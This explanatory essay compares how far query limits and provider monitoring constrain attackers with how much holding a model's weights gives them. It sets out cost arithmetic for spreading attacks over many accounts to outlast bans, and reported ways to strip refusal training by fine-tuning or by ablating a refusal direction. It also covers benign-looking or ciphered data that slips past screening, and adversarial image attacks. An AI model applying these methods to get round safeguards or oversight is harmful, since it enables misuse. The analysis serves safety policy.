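# How far query limits constrain attackers compared with access to model weights

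## Querying a model and holding its weights: what each lets an attacker do

People use large AI models in two ways. Most send text to a company that runs the model on its own computers and returns an answer; each such exchange is a query. Some companies instead publish the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone can download and run. A company that answers queries can count them, cap them, read them and close the sender's account. It can do none of this when someone runs the model on their own machine, whether they downloaded the weights or stole them. How much query limits constrain someone trying to misuse a model, compared with having the weights, therefore depends largely on how many queries an attack takes, what they cost, and how many accounts the attacker loses along the way.

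### What the file contains

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some further learned numbers, and puts every result through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a language model the input is text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last layer produces a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

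p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Providers that disclose probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, which in this example are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A log probability near zero means the model scored the token as almost certain, as Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains. The differences between log probabilities are the same as those between the logits, so anyone who receives the log probabilities also knows the logits, up to a constant added to all of them.

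Training sets the weights by reducing a measure of error, the loss. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Companies use it for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training works by changing the weights, so anyone who can train the model further can also undo it. An attacker can also take the gradient with respect to the prompt instead of the weights, which shows which changes of wording would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. Computing either gradient requires the weights.

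Providers also put safeguards around the model, such as classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers) and account bans. A person who runs the model themselves can leave these out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of recommendations on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), concedes that nobody can contain these models after release and that others can fine-tune them to get around their built-in safeguards.

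### Five levels of access

Several levels of access lie between seeing only a model's yes-or-no answers and having the whole we weights file. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts techniques for testing a model by the access each one needs. The paper is about auditors, outside examiners who look for a model's faults, but an attacker can use the same techniques.

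With hard-label access, the service returns the least it can, which is only a decision such as "blocked" or "not blocked". Each answer carries at most one bit, and the attacker has to keep changing the input and resending it to see whether the decision changes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists more detailed outputs for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. In increasing order of detail, these are the top label with its score, the top few scores, all the scores, and the raw logits.

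An ordinary chatbot returns text. This is still black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but a page of text holds far more information than a yes or no. The attacker can read a refusal and reword the request, or use the answers as training data for another model. Casper and colleagues also place transfer attacks at this level, in which the attacker develops a prompt on another model whose weights are available and then tries it on the target. Open-weight models can therefore help with attacks on closed ones.

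Token probabilities let an attacker measure progress. Suppose a prompt draws a refusal whose first token had a probability of 0.99. After a small change of wording, the model gives the same refusal, but the probability has dropped to 0.95. An attacker who sees only the text can't tell the two attempts apart, while one who also sees the probabilities can tell that the second came closer. Casper and colleagues call this grey-box access, because it reveals some of the model's inner workings. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists an option to return log probabilities and another that adds a number chosen by the customer to a token's logit before sampling. The page warns that support varies by model, and the first option seems to be disappearing on newer models. A developer who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's forum got no log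 probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that none of the company's reasoning models had offered them since o1-preview. These are customers' reports, and neither gives a company's reason for the change.

A provider's fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without giving them access to those weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on its own machines, and the customer sends queries to the result. An attacker can use this to alter weights, including those that produce refusals, but the provider can inspect the uploaded examples and all later traffic. OpenAI is phasing out this level of access. It stopped new organizations from creating fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026, shut out most inactive customers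 on 2 July, and will stop accepting new jobs from anyone on 6 January 2027. Versions that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

Someone who holds a model's weights has white-box access and can compute gradients, retrain the model, and alter the values passed between its layers while it runs. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model through the provider's systems but cannot copy its parameters. Their table of techniques shows no other difference between the two kinds of access. Being unable to copy the parameters matters little to an auditor, but it matters a great deal to the provider, because anyone with a copy can use the model without being subject to the provider's limits, logs or bans.

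A higher level of access does not always include everything the lower levels offer. For example, a fine-tuning service may withhold probabilities. But stronger access generally brings its holder closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, resources aside, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

### Removing safeguards and copying capabilities

Attackers have one of two aims. Some want harmful help from the existing model and have to get past its safeguards. Others want their own model with the same abilities, without paying to develop it. An attacker who holds the weights has already achieved the second aim and needs only some fine-tuning to achieve the first, at a price given in the next section. Both aims take work for an attacker who can only query the model, and how much depends heavily on how good a copy the attacker needs.

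Jagielski and colleagues explain that no number of queries will yield the exact weights of an ordinary ReLU network, because different weights can produce the same outputs. If a neuron, one unit in a layer, multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, an input of 5 gives 30. Doubling the first weight to 4 and halving the second to 1.5 still gives 30, and the output for every other input also stays the same. Reordering the neurons within a layer, or adding dead ones that never contribute to the output, doesn't change the outputs either. The most an attacker can hope for from queries is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on every input. Model extraction means recovering either the weights, up to changes like these that don't affect the output, or a function equal to the model.

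Most attackers can make do with an imperfect copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree, from task accuracy, the share on which the copy is right. The two differ when the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy must repeat them. High task accuracy can take very few queries. In one experiment, the researchers attacked a classifier of house-number photographs that was right 97.36% of the time. They had the same training pictures without the labels, asked the classifier to label just 250 of them, and trained a copy that was right 95.82% of the time. However, the classifier had only ten possible answers and the attackers started with a large stock of suitable pictures, so this result is a poor guide to how many queries it would take to copy a language model.

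Fidelity was much harder to get by training. The team trained copies on the original's answers to small pictures of clothing, and gave some of them the same random starting point and order of examples as the original. Even those copies agreed with the original on only 65.7% of random noise inputs, compared with 93.7% of test pictures. When the original is a language model, training on its outputs to gain some of its abilities is called distillation. Distillation can be expected to copy only the model's behaviour, with gaps where the attacker did not query it.

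Whether the gaps between a copy and the original matter depends on the attacker's motive. A competitor who wants a useful product can tolerate them. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish such theft from reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy with white-box methods and then uses the attacks that work on it against the original. An attacker can use reconnaissance as a step towards removing the original's safeguards, but the copy has to fail where the original fails.

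### Rate limits, query budgets and monitoring

A rate limit caps the queries or tokens that one account may use in a given time. A query budget is the total number of queries an attacker can make before the provider steps in or the money runs out. According to Anthropic's customer page *Rate limits*, an organization may send Claude Opus 5.5 between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute, depending on its tier. The standard tiers also have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. If each request cost one cent, an organization sending 4,000 a minute would reach the $500 cap in twelve and a half minutes, and one sending 13,000 a minute would reach the $200,000 cap in about 26 hours. Over a long attack, the spending cap therefore restricts the number of queries more than the rate limit does. New customers may start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as a measure against fraud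 and abuse, and established customers can ask for higher ones.

Both kinds of cap apply per account. Anthropic sets them per organization. OpenAI sets rate limits per organization and per project, and an approved monthly usage limit per organization. A person who opens ten accounts gets ten allowances, because each account's usage is counted separately.

Monitoring is the provider's analysis of traffic to find and stop abuse. It is the only measure that compares accounts, so only it can reveal connections between them, which may not be visible in any single query. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks for the work of an expert data analyst and is harmless by itself. The company grew suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods, matching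 metadata and synchronized timing helped link accounts. Monitoring is limited because operators of proxy networks, who resell access through large pools of accounts, replace each account the company bans.

### What an attack costs

Attacks can be compared by how many queries they use, how much money, time and skill they take, and how many flags or banned accounts they lead to. A flag is a record that a safeguard judged a query or an answer to be suspect. Skill is the hardest of these to measure, and the amount needed tends to fall because others can reuse the methods that experts publish. An attacker who has the weights still pays for hardware and needs some skill, but queries take only computing time and no one flags them.

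Two relations tie the costs of a query attack together. Suppose an attack needs Q queries, and the attacker runs N accounts at once, each allowed r queries a day. The attack fits into T days if

Q ≤ N × r × T

Take an invented attack of 600,000 queries against a service that allows each account 1,000 a day. One account would need 600 days. Twenty accounts finish in 30. So a rate limit by itself sets a price in accounts or in patience, and leaves the attacker to choose between them. (Where a spending cap is tighter than the rate limit, r has to come from the cap.)

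Bans determine how many accounts the attacker uses up in total. If the attack raises F flags and the provider bans an account after k flags, the attack uses up about F/k accounts. If one query in a thousand raises a flag in the same invented attack, and the provider bans an account at its third flag, the attack raises 600 flags and uses up 200 accounts. The attacker still runs only twenty accounts at a time, but has to replace each one after three days.

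This arithmetic assumes that each flag counts only against the account that triggered it. If the provider learns through monitoring that the twenty accounts belong together, it can add up their flags and ban the whole group at the third flag. A group would then last less than four hours, and the attack would use up 4,000 accounts instead of 200. The provider could also lower k, but safeguards sometimes flag honest customers, and a low k would get them banned too.

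### Shevlane's case for structured access

The best-known argument for keeping a model behind a service comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane observes that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work on the right computer. A developer who runs the model as a service can let people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can then set "use controls" on who uses the model and for what, and "modification and reproduction controls" that stop users from removing the use controls or building a version without them. Shevlane counts query quotas among the checks on model stealing.

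On this view, partial disclosure does not solve the problem, because any amount of information about a model that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. The researchers released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had full use of the model, while the others could not generate text with it.

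A developer who shares information "cannot later change their mind and revoke" it, and the recipients can pass it on. If the developer runs a service instead, they can watch how people use it, change the rules, block offenders and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become apparent only when they are already irreversible. Controlled access gives people time to learn what a model does while its developer can still withdraw it.

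Critics object that this gives AI companies a great deal of power, which they may use badly or in their own commercial interest. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user use the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it. The weak would not necessarily gain most from open release either, just as selling handcuffs more widely does not give more people the power to arrest. This reply is fair, but companies keep their discretion unless an outside body constrains them. Shevlane therefore suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access.

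Providers routinely withdraw models. OpenAI, for example, will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice. But withdrawal only ends access to the service. Customers keep the answers they have already received, and if a customer has trained a new model on those answers, the provider cannot recall that model's weights, just as it cannot recall weights it has released itself. Anthropic expects models made by illicit distillation to lack the original's safeguards.

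## Removing refusals by fine-tuning, with the weights and through a provider's service

Fine-tuning is a good test of how much access to the weights helps attackers, because they can fine-tune either their own copy of a model or one hosted by a provider, through its fine-tuning service. Removing refusals this way takes so few examples and queries that rate limits hardly affect it, so the provider has to rely on other checks.

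### Why a little training is enough

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a vast collection. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Refusal training mostly changes whether the model answers. The knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, so an attacker doesn't have to teach the model the subject.

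Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this on their own versions of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, or weights. A version they trained without safety examples scored 63% on their measure of harmfulness, while one trained with about 7,700 safety examples scored 3%. Training this safer version on a hundred harmful examples raised its score to 64%, about the same as the version that had no safety training.

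An earlier experiment, described in a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, models answered requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although the researchers had never trained them on those tasks. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails from bad behaviour that was already there, rather than adding new behaviour.

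A customer who means no harm can do some of the same damage. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, the safer version's score rose from 3% to 32% after training on ordinary instructions and answers, and to 30% after training on summaries of chat messages. The reasons are only partly clear, but the team found that safeguards held up less well, by as much as 10.33 percentage points, when the safety examples resembled the later training data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers it had written itself. Its harmfulness rose much less than after training on the original answers to the same questions, so the new material seems to do more damage than retraining itself.

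As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which act as the text's coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction in this space that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Blocking it made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Someone with the weights can remove the direction permanently without further training. This leaves what the model represents along other directions mostly unchanged, which helps explain why its abilities survive.

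### The attack with the weights

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the refusal training from the 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using a single GPU. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, the model refused all of the unsafe test instructions before the attack and about 1% of them afterwards.

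*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how the effect of removing safeguards changes with model size. It tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on dangerous biology questions, before and after the safeguards were removed. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, though one of the 70-billion-parameter models complied more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. It barely changed the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%.

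The researchers combined the two measurements by multiplying them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this number after removal minus the number before. Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The small model's number rises from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5, and the large model's rises from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. The two models look almost equally safe until someone removes the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also widens with model size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

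These numbers are only a rough guide to real danger. The knowledge questions are harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that a model that answers them well may do worse on a dangerous task. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the smallest model's 55% overstates its knowledge. But the comparison does undermine the common practice of testing open-weight models only with their safeguards in place. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published that any of the three had tested its models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

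Models that the team fine-tuned to remove refusals usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Removing the refusal direction had no such effect and takes less computing. The team did not manage to try this second method on the 405-billion-parameter model, so the only results for that size, the largest, come from fine-tuning.

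Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *TOKEN BUNCHER* that their attacks on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). An attacker could instead take a pretrained model that has had no refusal training and teach it to follow instructions. Published projects of that kind used 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the attack costs less than $6 and the alternative costs $1,500 to $7,700. The ratio is approximate because the projects used different chips and the most expensive one trained a 13-billion-parameter model. Neither figure includes pretraining, which costs far more but which the attacker gets for free with the weights.

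The training method also affects how readily the resulting model complies and how well it performs. Feng and colleagues compared training on ready-made harmful answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning removed refusals more thoroughly, and the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 25.2% less. An attacker can therefore remove refusals without losing much of the model's ability.

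*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many people who download a model have neither the skill nor the motive to remove its safeguards, and its concern is with highly motivated attackers. Not every attacker needs that skill, because anyone who removes the safeguards can post the modified model online for others to download.

### Hardware for the largest models

With larger models the main obstacle is memory. The weights have to fit into the GPUs' memory, and the space they take up is easy to work out:

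memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes (half precision). Dombrowski and colleagues used a machine with eight Nvidia H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 640 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the largest model their toolkit can modify on such a machine has about 300 billion parameters and takes up 600 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit. Storing each weight in one byte, a form of compression called quantization, shrinks the model to 405 gigabytes. The team fine-tuned this compressed version with code separate from the toolkit.

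Open-weight models had reached a trillion parameters by July 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. A model of that size takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, 1,000 at one byte and 500 at half a byte. Only the half-byte version fits in the memory of a machine with eight H100s, and running or training the model takes additional memory. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the computing needed for each answer, but the attacker still has to keep the whole model in memory.

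Two such machines would hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. Renting them would cost $48 an hour at the same assumed rate of $3 per GPU-hour. A home computer could not run a model this large, but a small group could afford to rent the machines, which it would need only while modifying or using the model. Dombrowski and colleagues expect that adding support for compressed models could let their toolkit handle more than a trillion parameters. The largest model on which they measured refusal removal has 405 billion parameters, so the cost for larger models is an extrapolation.

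### The attack through a service

In 2023, attackers could also remove refusals without the weights, and for less money. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, uploaded ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20. Stanford HAI's brief describes this experiment. The researchers also got past the provider's data screening, achieving a similar effect with 10 to 100 examples that were not openly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, then did the same to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with 340 examples and reported a 95% success rate.

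In 2023, removing refusals cost up to $200 for Llama 2 70B, whose weights are public, and up to 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its provider's fine-tuning service. The service was cheaper because the provider spread the cost of its hardware over many customers and charged only for the small amount of training. These prices don't support the claim in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public. The models differ, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but the weights were clearly not more useful to an attacker because of price.

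The proposal's claim that removal is irreversible once the weights are public is better supported. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Anyone who removed the refusals from one of these models in 2023 could use it only through OpenAI, which could withdraw it, while a modified copy of Llama 2 70B from the same year still works.

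Providers could also improve their checks. In June 2025 Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same two sets of ordinary questions and answers, then tested each model with 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the open-weight models considerably more harmful in every case, but it made GPT-4o-mini less harmful. GPT-4o-mini's training log shows that OpenAI evaluated the finished model against its usage policies for about 13 minutes before letting the customer use it. The open-weight models did not go through this stage.

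Training GPT-4o-mini cost the team $17.42 on one data set and $37.95 on the other. Partway through the tests, OpenAI emailed them a warning that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the 440 requests were about promoting political beliefs. The team could not resolve the matter before their deadline and carried on without those ten requests, an interruption that a researcher testing a downloaded model would not have faced.

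The experiment used harmless training data, so it provides little evidence of how the service would cope with a deliberate attack. The researchers also could not see what safeguards OpenAI applied, or whether it applied them during training or afterwards. The safeguards were incomplete. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did comply with a request for hate speech, its answer was sometimes more toxic than any the original model had given.

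### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which closes to its remaining customers in January 2027, covers only older models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, but no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini. The company has scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown in October 2026.

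Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, under its own rules. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft company blog). So if one company closes its fine-tuning service, fine-tuning its models may still be possible through another.

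Google offers fine-tuning for a more recent model. The examples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* use Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models. The guide includes an optional evaluation of the tuned model, which measures its performance and is not a safety check.

Anthropic has restricted fine-tuning more than the other large developers. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced what was then the only managed service where customers could fine-tune a Claude model, and that model was Anthropic's most compact at the time. Claude 3 Haiku is still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, where most of the others are Amazon's Nova models and Meta's open-weight Llama models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on 20 April 2026,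 according to its *Model deprecations*. Amazon sets its own retirement dates, so Anthropic's date does not show whether Amazon's customers can still start new training jobs.

The published lists therefore offer an attacker mostly older or smaller models. Customers with private arrangements may have more choice, but they have a contract with the provider and are easier to identify.

### How providers check a fine-tuning job

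OpenAI tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 categories of harm, including violence, hate, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. That information helps an honest customer fix their data, but also gives an attacker some feedback between attempts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations.

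Microsoft has described two checks on fine-tuning in its Azure cloud. It first screens the training data, and the job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful answers before making it available. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails the first check, but the attempt gives it evidence against the attacker's account.

Screening the examples is the weaker of the two checks, since harmless-looking data can also remove refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested a more thorough approach, having an AI agent audit each fine-tuning job. With its best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones. It detected some attacks that hide their content in a cipher and get past both data screening and ordinary safety tests. It had more trouble with legitimate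 jobs that accidentally weakened safety slightly.

A false alarm rate of 1% is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are attacks. The agent would catch about 56 attacks and wrongly flag about 999 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. The provider could not ban customers based on the agent's flags alone, and would need people or a second test to check the alarms.

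If each attempt has a 43.8% chance of escaping detection and a detected attempt costs one account, an attacker loses on average 1.3 accounts before one job escapes detection. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they would not be if the provider recognised the second upload as a variation of the first. Even after a job escapes detection, the provider can still monitor how the attacker uses the fine-tuned model.

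### Training the weights to resist

A developer who wants to publish weights can try to make the safeguards hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposes a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. The paper reports that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

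Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise. They defeated the protections with small changes to how they carried out the attack. In some cases they changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their criticism applies to the whole approach, because a developer can test a defence against only a limited number of attacks before release, while an attacker with the weights can keep trying variations on fresh copies. A service could cut off these attempts, but the publisher of the weights never learns of them.

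Attackers can also avoid fine-tuning by removing the model's refusal direction, which involves no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested this attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one with TAR and one with SEAM, a defence that damages the model's abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The percentages show how often the models gave harmful answers to two sets of test requests, BeaverTails and AdvBench.

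| Model | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM gave hardly any protection against an attack it was not built for. TAR did better, especially on BeaverTails, but the model still answered most AdvBench requests.

The defence in Feng and colleagues' paper, TokenBuncher, is a response to reinforcement learning. An attacker using that method has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each of them. Training then favours an answer according to its advantage, which in the simplest form is its score *R* minus the average score of the group:

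A_i = R_i − R̄

If the model always writes the same refusal, every answer gets the same score, every advantage is zero and there is nothing to learn from. TokenBuncher therefore trains the model to be very sure of its refusals. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, calculated from the probabilities *p* of the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

With two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. It falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 0.99. A second part of the defence makes the model produce nonsense on harmful questions if the attacker forces it away from its refusals. Under attack by reinforcement learning, TokenBuncher reduced the harmfulness score by 52.4%, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise, and lowered the model's performance on ordinary tasks by only 0.3%. The team tried various ways of getting round their own defence and reported that it held.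 TAR's designers had also tested their own defence, so attacks by outsiders will be more informative.

All of these defences protect knowledge that is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out by removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. The earlier attacks that Feng and colleagues list used at most 2,500 steps. The team saw no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

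Filtering works better because a few fine-tuning examples can get a model to share knowledge it has, but cannot supply a body of knowledge it lacks. A determined attacker could still find suitable text and train on a lot of it, but this takes more work. They could also put the missing information into the prompt without changing the weights, for instance with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models were able to use information supplied this way.

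Developers can filter specialised texts on pathogens out of the pretraining data without much harm to the model's general usefulness. It is much harder to remove the ability to write malicious software from a model that has to be good at programming, because the two draw on largely the same skills. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot change models that people have already downloaded.

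### How much harm removal adds

Removing a model's refusals matters only if it gives the attacker help they could not have had otherwise. OpenAI investigated this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals and also used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. They wanted to find out what a skilled and well-funded attacker might achieve.

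The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The study is a much better test than checking whether a finished model refuses, and it addresses Dombrowski and colleagues' complaint that developers don't test models in the form an attacker would use.

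The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the one with open-weight models. An attacker could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, with its safeguards and monitoring, so a weaker model without these could still be more useful to them. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem because the attacker already has those models, but its conclusion depends on which other models are available at the time of release.

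This way of judging a release follows Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for measuring marginal risk, meaning the additional risk from an open model compared with what people can already do using closed models, the internet and other existing technology. If a model repeats information that anyone can find with a search engine, its lack of safeguards adds little risk. They argue that an analysis should also account for existing defences, such as spam filters against AI-written phishing emails, and for how easily society could develop new ones. They reviewed earlier research on misuse and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

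The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a compatible conclusion the same year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

The main reply to the argument is that total risk can keep growing even if each developer's model adds little to the risk from those already released. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Together they add 20 points. Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can answer that an analyst can choose an earlier baseline, such as a world without any open models. That would measure the total, but no single developer is responsible for it or can undo it by holding back one model. Marginal risk is therefore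 a sensible way to judge one release, but it is poorly suited to deciding how much total risk to accept from a series of releases.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting weights because attackers have removed safeguards through commercial fine-tuning services as well as from downloaded models, so restrictions would address only one route. This argument was strong in 2023, when anyone could remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for 20 cents. It is weaker now that OpenAI tests fine-tuned models before customers can use them and is closing its fine-tuning service. As that alternative disappears, attackers gain more from having published weights. The marginal risk of those weights can therefore rise after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

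## Attacking image classifiers by query: what losing the gradient costs

Removing refusals through a fine-tuning service takes so few queries that limiting queries achieves little. Query limits matter more when the attacker can't change the model and has to search for an input it gets wrong. The oldest well-measured comparison comes from image classifiers, because researchers can attack the same classifier with and without its weights and compare how many queries each attack takes.

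An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of skiers so that Google's commercial image service labelled it "dog", though it still looked like skiers. The same method can get nudity and other banned pictures past the classifiers that websites use to block them. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, which is harder.

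### What one gradient tells the attacker

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. The attacker can measure progress by the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier is wrong. The gradient of the margin has one entry *g* for each number in the picture, and for small changes δ it predicts the effect of changing all of them at once:

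change in margin ≈ Σ g_i δ_i

If the attacker may change each number by at most ε, the best choice is to lower it by ε where *g* is positive and raise it by ε where *g* is negative, so that every change reduces the margin.

The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues tested takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. They set ε at 0.05, which let each number change by about 13 of 255 brightness steps. If every entry of the gradient had a size of 0.001, following it would lower the margin by about 13.4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by only about 0.03. Following the gradient is therefore about 500 times as effective, which is why changes too small to notice can fool a classifier.

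An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient with little computation. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, notes that a program can compute a whole gradient with at most about four times the computation needed for the function itself, however many inputs there are. The prediction above holds only for small changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. A 50-step attack takes no more computation than classifying about 200 pictures.

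### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can only send queries, but receives the scores, can still measure the gradient by finite differences. They send the original picture, then a copy with one number raised by a small amount *h*, and compare the margins *L*:

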